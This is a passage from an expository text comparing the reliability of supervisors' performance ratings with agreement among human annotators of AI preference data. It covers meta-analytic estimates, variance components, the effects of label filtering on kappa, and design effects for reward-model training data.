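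Zhou and colleagues also found 0.65, from 132 samples, in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024). They changed how much each study counts toward the average. Suppose ten studies of 100 employees each find a reliability of 0.70, and one study of 10,000 finds 0.50. Weighting by size gives an average of 0.52, because most of the employees are in the large study. Counting every study equally gives 0.68. Their method accounts for real differences between studies as well as sampling error, and the more the studies really differ, the closer it comes to equal weights. The change in weighting probably explains part of the rise, and their larger collection of studies may explain some of the rest.

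They found a reliability of 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, and they advise against using any single average. Researchers should use a figure for the job they are studying, or measure reliability in their own organization.

Because the two meta-analyses agree, 0.65 is a better default than 0.52. With 0.65, the corrected correlation for cognitive ability tests is 0.36 instead of 0.40, and an employer who wants a reliability of at least 0.80 needs to average three supervisors' ratings instead of four.

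Still, 0.65 is far above what the studies with seven raters found, where individual raters accounted for more than half of the variance. In the sample of 22,420 managers, two bosses' scores for different qualities had a correlation of about 0.25. Some of the gap arises because those ratees were managers and each score covered only one quality. The second boss may also have been a distant senior leader of the kind Speer and colleagues excluded. Nobody has shown that these differences explain the whole gap.

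### 25%, 52.5% or 67.7% of the same variance

In August 2024 two groups of psychologists used the same table of variance components to reach very different conclusions about hiring tests. Foster and colleagues point out that applicants usually take these tests before they meet the person who will rate them, so a test can't predict how lenient that person will be or whether the two will get along. It can predict only the part of the rating that is due to the employee, which they put at about 25%.

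They conclude that we should judge tests against that 25% rather than the whole variance of the ratings. A test that correlates 0.20 with ratings explains only 4% of their total variance, but this is 16% of the predictable variance. A combination of cognitive ability tests, structured interviews, emotional intelligence tests and personality questionnaires explains 16.4% of the total, or about 66% of what is predictable. If so, better tests could improve prediction only a little.

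Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, reply that far more of the variance is predictable. They argue that anything raters agree on about an employee could in principle be predicted, even if it concerns only one quality or only raters in one position agree on it. Suppose supervisors agree that an employee does the assigned work well but rarely helps colleagues. That difference is a fact about the employee, and a test might well predict it, but Foster and colleagues count only what the two qualities have in common.

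Both groups rely on the 2020 analysis in which Jackson and colleagues estimated components for the first British sample, with raters from all positions. The table below groups those components and shows how each calculation treats them. Sackett and colleagues make two calculations because a reaction to one question, such as how well a manager gives feedback, may or may not be of interest.

| Component (variance) | Foster and colleagues | Sackett and colleagues, raters and questions as error | Sackett and colleagues, only raters as error |
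|---|---|---|---|
| General performance (0.0642) | predictable | predictable | predictable |
| View of the manager shared within a position (0.0604) | not predictable | predictable | predictable |
| Performance on a particular quality (0.0032) | not predictable | predictable | predictable |
| Manager's standing on a particular question (0.0370) | not predictable | not predictable | predictable |
| All effects of individual raters, and noise (0.0788) | not predictable | not predictable | not predictable |
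| Average generosity of each position (0.0712) | in the total | left out | left out |
| Predictable variance | 0.0642 | 0.1278 | 0.1648 |
| Total | 0.3148 | 0.2436 | 0.2436 |
| Predictable share | 20.4% | 52.5% | 67.7% |

(The 20.4% is for answers to single questions. For scores averaged over questions and raters, the same component rises to about 30%, and Foster and colleagues settled on 25% as a round figure between the two.)

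The two sides also use different totals. Sackett and colleagues are right to leave out the average generosity of each position when all positions rate everyone, because it then can't affect how managers compare. But the choice of total matters less than what each side counts as predictable, since dividing general performance by the smaller total would raise its share only from 20.4% to 26.4%.

The view shared by raters in the same position makes the most difference. Sackett and colleagues point out that most hiring research uses ratings from supervisors alone. In such data, whatever supervisors agree on appears as general performance, whether or not peers would agree. If the aim is to predict supervisors' ratings, the view supervisors share should clearly be counted as predictable. Foster and colleagues would have a better case if the aim were to predict what everyone at work thinks of the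 employee.

With 67.7% as the ceiling, the test with a correlation of 0.20 explains 5.9% of the predictable variance, barely more than the original 4%. The combination of tests explains 24%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### The rater components in the shared data look too small

Sackett and colleagues are reassured that their 67.7% is close to the 0.65 in the recent meta-analyses, one of which Sackett co-wrote. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 2020 components for individual raters appear far too small to describe single raters when compared with the 2022 estimates for the supervisors in the same sample.

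| Variance component | All positions, 2020 | Supervisors only, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| General performance, including the position's view | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Performance on a particular quality | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Manager's standing on a particular question | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| Rater's own view of the manager | 0.019 | 0.141 |
| Leniency | 0.014 | 0.091 |
| Noise | 0.038 | 0.375 |

The components that don't involve individual raters are similar in the two analyses, but those that do are between six and ten times larger in 2022. The researchers scaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1 in both analyses, so the components should add up to about 1. They add up to 0.98 in 2022 but only 0.37 in 2020.

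Jackson and colleagues attributed the much lower reliability of supervisors' ratings in 2022 than in 2020 to the omission of position effects. Omitting those effects does change the percentages, but it can't make noise ten times larger. A likelier cause is a multiplier that they applied to the rater components in 2020, taken from the 2008 paper on ill-structured measurement designs. It reduces the effect of leniency when several raters' scores are averaged, and for raters who don't overlap it equals one divided by the number of raters. Each manager in the first sample had about ten raters, which roughly fits the gap. The multiplier doesn't fully explain the results, because the rater components in the second sample differ more than twentyfold.

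If this is right, the rater shares in the 2020 analysis, 17% and 6%, are small because it treated the effects of individual raters as if they had already been averaged away, so they don't show that British raters agreed unusually well. The 52.5% and 67.7% have the same flaw. When Jackson and colleagues did the equivalent calculations for one supervisor answering one question, they got 14% and 20%.

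The two sides still disagree about what to count, though both ceilings are lower. For one supervisor's score on one quality, about 30% of the variance is common to supervisors, and the 2020 split suggests that roughly half of this is common to all positions. Sackett and colleagues' method would then give a ceiling of about 30% in this sample, and Foster and colleagues' method about 15%. For hiring research in general, the direct estimates of 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees are a safer guide than either side's reading of this table.

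### Error for which purpose?

Foster and colleagues set a low ceiling for hiring tests, but they don't treat the rest of the variance as error. They argue that business owners hiring an assistant should want to know whom they themselves will value, not whom supervisors value on average. They propose that large employers first hire people likely to do well under any supervisor, then find out how much weight each supervisor gives to different parts of the job and match people to supervisors accordingly. The interaction between supervisor and employee gets in the way of the first step, but it is what the employer is trying to predict in the second.

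Jackson and colleagues state the general principle that the reliability of a set of scores depends on how someone will use them. Their 2022 estimates for one supervisor's score on one quality show how much reliability can vary with the use.

| Use of the score | What counts as signal | Signal as a share of relevant variance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what another supervisor would say | what supervisors agree on | 30% |
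| Comparing one supervisor's staff as that supervisor sees them | the same, plus the supervisor's own view | 93% |
| Predicting the score this supervisor gives | the same, plus leniency | 94% |

Leniency does not affect the middle row, because all the staff there have the same supervisor. The two high figures are upper limits, because they include the effects of passing moods.

These percentages don't show whether a supervisor's view is correct. A supervisor who consistently favors former classmates and one who consistently notices quiet competence would both contribute to the 93%. An employer who wants to reward good work, not just learn what supervisors think of it, needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as results on the job.

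An ordinary reward model is trained to predict roughly what a large pool of similar annotators would prefer, which is much the same target as that of the 0.52 correction. For that purpose, an annotator's personal taste is error, even when it is well founded. Murphy and DeShon's explanation for disagreement between supervisors also applies less to annotators, because two annotators who judge the same response see the same text. Their disagreements must come mostly from how carefully they read it, what they know and what they value.

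## Choosing between two responses: which rater effects disappear and which remain

A supervisor usually scores each employee separately, whereas an annotator usually sees two responses side by side and picks the better one. The annotator doesn't have to score either response, so it makes no difference whether they are generous or severe. This is an advantage, because leniency made up 22% of the variance in one supervisor's score for one quality at the British manufacturing company. But the other rater effects remain, and comparing responses introduces a few new ones.

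### What cancels when one person judges both responses

Suppose an annotator privately scores responses $i$ and $j$ and picks the one with the higher score. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$Y_{ri} - Y_{rj} = (q_i - q_j) + \left[(ql)_{ri} - (ql)_{rj}\right] + (e_{ri} - e_{rj})$$

The overall average and the rater's leniency appear in both scores, so they cancel. In the earlier table of three raters, Response A leads Response B by two points on average, and the raters' departures from that lead (+2, +1 and −3) are entirely interaction and noise.

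Real annotators also differ in how sharply they discriminate and in how far they lean toward whichever response they read first. If $i$ is the response shown first, a fuller version of the equation is

$$Y_{ri} - Y_{rj} = a_r(q_i - q_j) + b_r + \left[(ql)_{ri} - (ql)_{rj}\right] + (e_{ri} - e_{rj})$$

The multiplier $a_r$ stretches or compresses the difference in quality, and $b_r$ is the annotator's pull toward the first position. (An ordinary analysis of variance would count differences in $a_r$ as part of the interaction.)

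A positive multiplier never reverses a preference by itself. Similarly, Raj (2026) proves in *PEBS* that an annotator's offset and slope don't change how their scores order the responses, as long as the slope is positive. But the multiplier determines how easily noise can reverse a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two responses differ by one point, an annotator with a multiplier of 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. This rises to 88% with a multiplier of 2 and falls to 62% with a multiplier of 0.5. An annotator who clicks at random has a multiplier of 0.

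A reward model with one score per response can't tell whether votes are split because annotators were inattentive or because the responses are similar in quality. Suppose two responses' scores differ by two points, so attentive annotators pick the better one 88% of the time, but half of the annotators click at random. The better response then wins 69% of the votes, from which the Bradley-Terry model infers a lead of only 0.8 points. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin between two responses.

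They also prove that comparisons alone can't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores. A constant added to both scores cancels, just as a rater's leniency does. Since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the zero point could differ from one prompt to the next. The comparisons could be the same whether both responses to a prompt were excellent or both were terrible.

A liking for long answers doesn't cancel either, unless the two responses are equally long. The part of that liking that all annotators share counts as quality, and the reward model will learn it. The part that varies between annotators is interaction. Both parts seem to exist. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier research found a bias toward long responses on average, but finds that individual annotators often disagree about how much detail they want.

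Developers can measure how strongly annotators as a group favor one position by averaging their ratings over many pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95, for 40,476 pairs rated from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The average was furthest from zero for pairs about computer code, at only −0.128. The annotators as a group therefore hardly favored either position. Some may still favor the first response and others the second, because opposite habits would cancel in the average.

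### Ways for scale habits to return

The cancellation is complete only if annotators are asked only to choose a response. Many projects also ask how much better the chosen response is, and annotators may differ in what they mean by "much better".

The labels in HelpSteer3-Preference suggest that annotators from different companies may differ in how strongly they state their preferences. Scale AI's annotators labeled the general, scientific and coding prompts, and their labels cluster near −2 and 2. Translated's annotators labeled the multilingual prompts, and their labels cluster near 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgments, but they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between responses. If a reward model is trained on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, a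 company's labeling habits could affect the learned reward as if they were differences in response quality.

The same annotators could also answer that neither response was valid. That is a judgment against a fixed standard, so severe annotators probably give it more often. Wang and colleagues removed every pair that received even one such label, so a single severe annotator could remove a pair from the data.

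In an earlier Nvidia data set, HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues took the difference between the two scores as the preference. Leniency cancels here too, unless it pushes both scores to the top of the scale. An annotator who gives every decent response a 5 will score two decent responses equally, and any preference between them is lost.

### What happened when supervisors compared employees

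Appraisal researchers have also tried asking raters to compare people. In one approach, the relative percentile method, a supervisor places each employee on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is the average employee. These ratings helped predict how 170 managers performed at an assessment center, beyond what conventional ratings could predict. *Is It All Relative?*, a review of research in organizational, social and personality psychology, concludes that comparative ratings tend to be more valid than absolute ones.

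In such research, ratings count as more valid when they relate more closely to other evidence about the person, which requires more than agreement among raters. But the literature is small. *Working With Social Comparisons in the Appraisal and Management of Performance* (2016) cites an estimate by Goffin and colleagues that less than 4% of published research on performance ratings had used comparative methods.

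Removing leniency should raise validity slightly. If leniency is 22% of the variance and is unrelated to performance, removing it multiplies any correlation with outside evidence by $1/\sqrt{0.78}$, or 1.13. A correlation of 0.30 would become 0.34. The relative percentile method may gain less, because a lenient supervisor can still place the whole team above 50. If the gains are larger, comparison must also help in some other way, perhaps by giving supervisors a clearer standard.

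Comparison can also hide real differences between groups. If each supervisor ranks only the members of one team, the rankings can't show whether one team is better than another, which could matter in a place like Ellington and Wilson's law enforcement agency. Reward models have the same problem with prompts, because the better of two answers to a prompt may still be bad.

### Agreement in data with several labels per pair

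To measure the remaining rater effects, researchers need more than one annotator to judge the same pair. Many preference data sets don't allow this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its own data with two well-known data sets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PRISM, each of which has only one annotator per prompt.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels from two datasets that have several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They could choose a response or declare a tie, and they marked each preference as significant or slight. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers restored the pairs with high disagreement that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

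A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

Such percentages depend on how many people vote, because each extra annotator might dissent. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead describes each pair by the fraction $p$ of annotators who chose the majority's response, leaving out ties. If a share $p$ of all annotators prefer one response, two annotators picked at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so a 73 to 27 split means 61% agreement. But a fraction based on a few votes makes opinion look more united than it is. Two annotators who choose by tossing a coin will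 be unanimous half the time, and four will be one time in eight.

Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can differ a lot from the plain agreement rate. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) covers 1,350 pairs of responses by AI agents that handle private information. Annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a response leaked something it shouldn't, and 75.8% of the time on whether it omitted something it should have included. Yet kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. Annotators marked just 16.5% of responses as omitting something, so two people assigning that label at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time, barely less than the 75.8% observed.

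The table includes the plain agreement rate where researchers reported it. The weighted kappas give more weight to a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" than to one between neighboring labels.

| Data | What annotators judged | Labels per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Responses to open-ended requests | 4 | weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | Responses to open-ended requests | 3 to 5 | weighted kappa 0.39 |
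| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | General, scientific, coding and multilingual responses | 3 kept | weighted kappa 0.89 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | Responses by agents that handle private information | about 2.6 | 78.1%, kappa 0.61 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Which argument is more persuasive | not comparable | 56.0%, alpha 0.12 |

The lowest figure comes from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which is mainly about a method for generating text. Its human judges agreed on the more persuasive of two arguments only slightly more often than coin tosses would. (Alpha is another measure corrected for chance.)

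### Why the 0.89 shows so little

Filtering alone can explain the high kappa in HelpSteer3-Preference, so the result does not show that careful recruitment can nearly eliminate disagreement. Wang and colleagues did recruit carefully, requiring a relevant degree for scientific prompts and work experience as a software engineer for coding prompts, but they also credit their filtering for the high kappa.

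After collecting three to five labels for a pair, they kept the three that were closest together. If those three still spanned more than 2 points, they dropped the pair. Labels of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2, for instance, would be reduced to 2, 2 and 1, and the annotators would look almost unanimous.

Suppose three annotators label every pair by rolling a die with the faces −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Of the 216 possible sets of three labels, 60 pass the filter, and in 54 of those all three labels favor the same response. The average squared difference between two labels is 1.47 if they come from the same passing set and 8.6 if they come from different passing sets. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of these numbers, or 0.83. It would be even higher if the filter could pick the best three of four or five random labels.

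Even random labels can score at least 0.83 after filtering, so a score of 0.89 is very weak evidence of how well the annotators agreed before the filter was applied. The same is true of the 0.878 that Wang and colleagues report for an earlier data set, HelpSteer2-Preference, which went through the same filter. The 0.39 for HelpSteer2, with the difficult pairs put back, is a much better guide to how well annotators agree.

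Filtering may still produce a better reward model if the dropped labels were mostly mistakes, but it would be harmful if they mostly reflected minority tastes.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each of their two collections and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 more pairs from each collection. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

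| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
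| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response went through the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither response is wrong. Another user told the system to pretend to be a database server. In one response, the system introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. The user probably wanted the second, but the instruction allows either.

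Safety refusals and pairs of refusals caused much of the disagreement in MultiPref and none in the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from an Anthropic collection about harmful requests. HelpSteer2's annotators may disagree about refusals just as much, but that disagreement can appear only when a prompt asks for something questionable.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' errors. The percentages are rough, since 38% of 50 pairs has a margin of error of about 13 points. The classifiers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

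A bigger problem is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses. They showed that two sensible people could disagree about a pair, but an annotator who picked the shorter answer may have no lasting preference for short answers and might pick the longer one tomorrow. In the rating equation, a real difference in length makes interaction possible but doesn't rule out noise. The cause is also uncertain for the ambiguous prompts, because an annotator may always read such prompts literally or may have done so only this time.

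Errors are no easier to classify. An annotator may miss a mistake through haste, which is noise, or through ignorance of the subject, which will affect every similar pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that annotators' judgments of whether a response is correct almost perfectly match their judgments of its overall quality. Annotators may well care most about correctness, but a halo effect would produce the same match.

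### Supervisors and annotators on one scale

Appraisal researchers report correlations, and many AI researchers report how often two people choose the same response. We can compare these two measures by imagining that two supervisors are asked which of two randomly chosen employees is better. Each answers according to the difference between the two scores they would give.

If the supervisors' scores correlate at $r$ after leniency is removed, these differences also correlate at $r$. Subtraction doubles the variance of quality, interaction and noise, so quality's share of the total variance stays the same.

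The rest is geometry. If the differences are normally distributed, we can treat each supervisor's opinion as an arrow and each pair of employees as a random direction on a circle. A supervisor prefers the first employee when the direction lies within 90 degrees of that supervisor's arrow. The angle $\theta$ between the two arrows satisfies $\cos\theta = r$, and the supervisors disagree for directions in two wedges of angle $\theta$ each. Those wedges take up $\theta/\pi$ of the circle, which gives

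$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0 gives 50% agreement, a correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, and only a perfect correlation gives 100%. Quadratically weighted kappa is close to a correlation when annotators use each label as often as one another, so the formula also gives a rough agreement rate for MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

| Judgments | Correlation | Agreement |
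|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, persuasiveness | 0.19 | 56% |
| British supervisors, one question, without leniency | 0.25 | 58% |
| MultiPref | 0.27 | 59% |
| British supervisors, one quality, without leniency | 0.37 | 62% |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.39 | 63% |
| Supervisors, average from 1996 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Supervisors, averages from 2023 and 2024 | 0.65 | 73% |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 0.77 | 78% |

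(For *STATe-of-Thoughts* and *PrivacyAlign*, the correlation is calculated from the agreement rate. The others go the opposite way.)

The British figures come from Jackson and colleagues' variance components. For one quality, leaving out leniency raises general performance's share of the variance from 29% to 37% (29/78).

Differences in leniency probably still lower the correlations of 0.52 and 0.65, because in many of the underlying studies different employees had different supervisors. If leniency made up 22% of the variance in those studies too, removing it would raise the correlations to about 0.67 and 0.83, and the agreement rates to 73% and 81%. These supervisors would then agree more often than annotators do in most of the preference data, though the 22% comes from a single company.

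So on ordinary open-ended requests, annotators agree about as often as the British supervisors would if they compared their managers in pairs. Removing leniency leaves plenty of disagreement in both settings.

### The same annotators can agree 50% or 90% of the time

How often raters agree depends on the pairs they compare as well as on the raters themselves. In the earlier invented example, where two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.375, they agree on 62% of random pairs, but developers can choose which pairs to show instead of drawing them at random.

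| Difference in quality between the two responses | Chance that a rater picks the better one | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation | 71% | 59% |
| 2 standard deviations | 86% | 76% |
| 3 standard deviations | 95% | 90% |

The raters are equally idiosyncratic in every row. Agreement will be high in a project that pairs a strong model with a weak one and low in a project that pairs two samples from one good model, even if both projects employ the same raters.

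The effect also appears in human labels. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed about 25% of the time. Agreement was highest for two simple baselines, where the right verdict was presumably obvious. One of these baselines gave random responses.

However, a language model's estimate of the gap between two responses may not predict human agreement well. *STATe-of-Thoughts* sorted its pairs of arguments by the difference between a model judge's scores. People agreed on 58% of the pairs with a small gap, 52% of those with a medium gap and 58% of those with a large one, so agreement was no higher for large gaps than for small ones.

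The choice of responses also affects which differences in taste the data can show. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that people within each country differed widely over whether they preferred answers with secular or traditional values. But across the 21 language models they tested, a set of four ordinary responses contained at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If both responses in a pair are secular, a religious annotator and a secular annotator may well pick the same response, and the data will show agreement despite the deep differences in their values.

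When the researchers asked a model for four responses that represented diverse values, that figure rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. It is one of the best sources for studying interaction, but its agreement rates would not be comparable with those for ordinary pairs, because the responses are meant to differ in ways that divide people. Annotators also choose among four responses, so chance agreement is 25% instead of 50%.

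Selection lowers the correlation between supervisors' ratings as well. Employers have already turned away applicants they expected to do badly and dismissed some employees who did, so those who remain are more alike than a random group would be.

Similar agreement rates can also have different causes, since two supervisors may have seen different work, while annotators always see the same text. The provisional correlation of 0.80 for raters who watch the same person at the same time corresponds to 80% agreement, but annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 appear to agree only about 60% of the time. Either the paired responses are much closer in quality than the workers those raters watched, or annotators' tastes and lapses of attention cause as much disagreement as seeing different work causes among supervisors.

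## Forty contractors: when pooling labels averages the rater out

Disagreement among annotators about a single pair of responses harms a reward model less than similar disagreement among supervisors harms an employee. An employee's score usually comes from one or two supervisors, and nobody uses other supervisors' ratings of other employees to improve it. A reward model instead applies one scoring rule fitted to every annotator's choices, so each score also depends on how other people judged similar responses.

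Suppose half the annotators like long responses and pick the longer of two otherwise equal ones 73% of the time, while the other half pick it 27% of the time. One person labels each pair, and the reward model doesn't receive that person's name. The longer response therefore wins half the time in the training data, and the model learns no bonus for length. The two preferences cancel even though no two people judged the same pair. This is the second big difference from performance appraisal, after the use of comparisons, which removes leniency.

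### Predicting contractors outside the training data

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is a useful historical case because its developers tested how well their reward models predicted the preferences of people whose labels they had held out of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Each comparison usually had only one labeler because of the cost.

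The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, well above the roughly 59% implied by MultiPref's kappa. Agreement was even higher, at 77.3%, in a second group from the same vendors who took no screening test and labeled no training data.

To test the reward models, the team split the training contractors into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4) and the choices of the fifth group with 69.6% (±0.9). Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on the fifth group, so the models had learned some habits of particular contractors, but most of what they had learned carried over to new ones.

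Some loss is unavoidable because the average taste of any 32 contractors differs slightly from everyone else's. The earlier formula linking correlation to agreement gives a rough estimate of the loss. Agreement of 72.6% corresponds to a correlation of 0.65, so about 65% of the variance is common to all contractors. If the other 35% is entirely steady taste, the average view of 32 contractors still contains 1/32 of it, about 1.1% of the variance, which a new contractor doesn't share. This multiplies the model's correlation with a new contractor's judgments by 65/66.1 and lowers its accuracy from 72.4% to about 72.0%. If a few people did most of the labeling, so that the 32 counted as only eight, accuracy would fall to about 70.7%.

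The actual loss was larger than either estimate, although the combined margin of error is about a point. If the 72.4% includes comparisons the models trained on, memorization may explain part of the gap. The models may also have learned to recognize some contractors from their prompts, since contractors wrote about a fifth of the prompts in the training set.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) contains a further hint that pooling removes individual quirks. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons. The largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. We would expect this if the model had averaged out each crowdworker's peculiarities, but the margin of error with that many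 comparisons is about 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What 40,000 labels are worth

Annotators' individual tastes average out only if there are enough annotators, because collecting more labels from the same people doesn't reduce the effect of their tastes. Survey statisticians measure this problem with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work.

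Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single label, and let $\rho$ be the share of it that comes from steady differences between annotators. If one annotator gives $m$ labels, averaging them shrinks everything except that annotator's taste. The variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective number of labels, which is how many would give an equally precise average if each came from a different person.

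If forty annotators give 1,000 labels each and $\rho$ is 0.05, the design effect is 50.95, and the 40,000 labels are equivalent to about 785 independent ones. If a thousand annotators give 40 labels each instead, the design effect is 2.95, and the 40,000 labels are equivalent to about 13,600 independent ones.

Even a $\rho$ of 0.05 allows for quite different tastes. If people pick the longer response half the time overall, annotators' personal rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Forty annotators then measure the overall rate to within about 3.5 percentage points either way, and a thousand measure it to within 0.8. Overestimating the rate by 3.5 percentage points would raise the longer response's score by an undeserved 0.14 under the Bradley-Terry model. That hardly affects any one comparison, but developers then train an AI system to score as highly as possible, and making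 its answers longer is an easy way to raise its score.

Once each annotator has given a few hundred labels, more labels from the same people add almost nothing. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that when a language model rates something repeatedly, the effective number of independent ratings cannot exceed $1/\rho$. By the same limit, if $\rho$ is 0.05 for annotators, each person's labels are equivalent to at most 20 independent ones, and forty people's labels to at most 800.

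The table shows the effective number for 40,000 labels.

| $\rho$ | 40 annotators | 200 annotators | 1,000 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,640 | 13,400 | 28,800 |
| 0.05 | 785 | 3,650 | 13,600 |
| 0.12 | 330 | 1,610 | 7,040 |

The 0.05 is assumed rather than measured from preference data, but survey research gives some sense of what is plausible. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* (Footman, 2021) cites a range of 1 to 12% for the share of variance in answers due to the interviewer, with most values below 2%. For a sensitive question about ending a pregnancy, Footman found 7% in Côte d'Ivoire and 24% in Nigeria, though some of that may reflect differences between the areas where interviewers worked. Annotators supply the answers themselves, while interviewers only ask the questions, so $\rho$ could easily be higher for a matter of taste than for an ordinary survey question.

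MultiPref has about 42,000 labels, close to the number in the example. *RE-PO* (2025) counts 227 annotators in MultiPref's training data. If they had equal workloads and $\rho$ were 0.05, the labels would be equivalent to about 4,100 independent ones.

The calculation applies to one taste at a time, and $\rho$ may be high for length but low for correctness. It also applies only to tastes that annotators carry from one prompt to the next. If an annotator dislikes one response for a reason that never comes up again, the dislike averages out as labels accumulate, even if the same annotator gives them all.

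### A few people doing most of the work

When workloads are unequal, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average number of labels per person for $m$ as a reasonable approximation. The approximation is poor when a few people produce most of the labels. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of their data.

Suppose 20 annotators give 1,600 labels each and 80 others give 100 each, for 40,000 in total. The correct $m$ is the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of labels. Here it is 1,300, which gives an effective number of about 600. Using the average workload of 400 would give about 1,900, which is too high because most labels come from people with far larger workloads. The 80 less active annotators make the pool look more varied than it is, because their labels have little influence.

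More recent projects can have skewed workloads too. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a data set of Icelandic blog comments, 170 annotators averaged 113.7 annotations each, but the median was only 27.5. Developers could limit this skew by capping each annotator's workload, much as Ouyang and colleagues used no more than 200 prompts from any one customer.

### Learning the annotator instead of the task

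Averaging over annotators also fails if a model can work out who gave a label. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three language data sets whose examples were written by the annotators. They first gave a language model each annotator's ID along with the text. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA (science questions), from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA (everyday questions), though the CommonsenseQA gain could be chance.

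They then trained a model to predict the annotator from the text alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA annotators, but below 0.5 for the five most prolific MNLI annotators.

In the last test, Geva and colleagues held out five groups of less active OpenBookQA annotators, one group at a time, so that none of the group's examples were in the training data. Accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than on a random set of examples of the same size. When they held out single prolific annotators instead, accuracy fell in only about half the cases, because some people write easier questions. To separate difficulty from familiarity, they moved 10 to 30% of a prolific annotator's examples into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the examples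 hadn't been especially hard. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, probably because MNLI has over 400,000 examples from 380 people and a more even spread of work, which made individual habits less useful to the model.

Losses this large are unlikely in ordinary preference data, where annotators usually judge text that someone else wrote. InstructGPT's loss of 2.8 points is a better guide. But a large loss is more likely when the same person writes the prompt and picks the response, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

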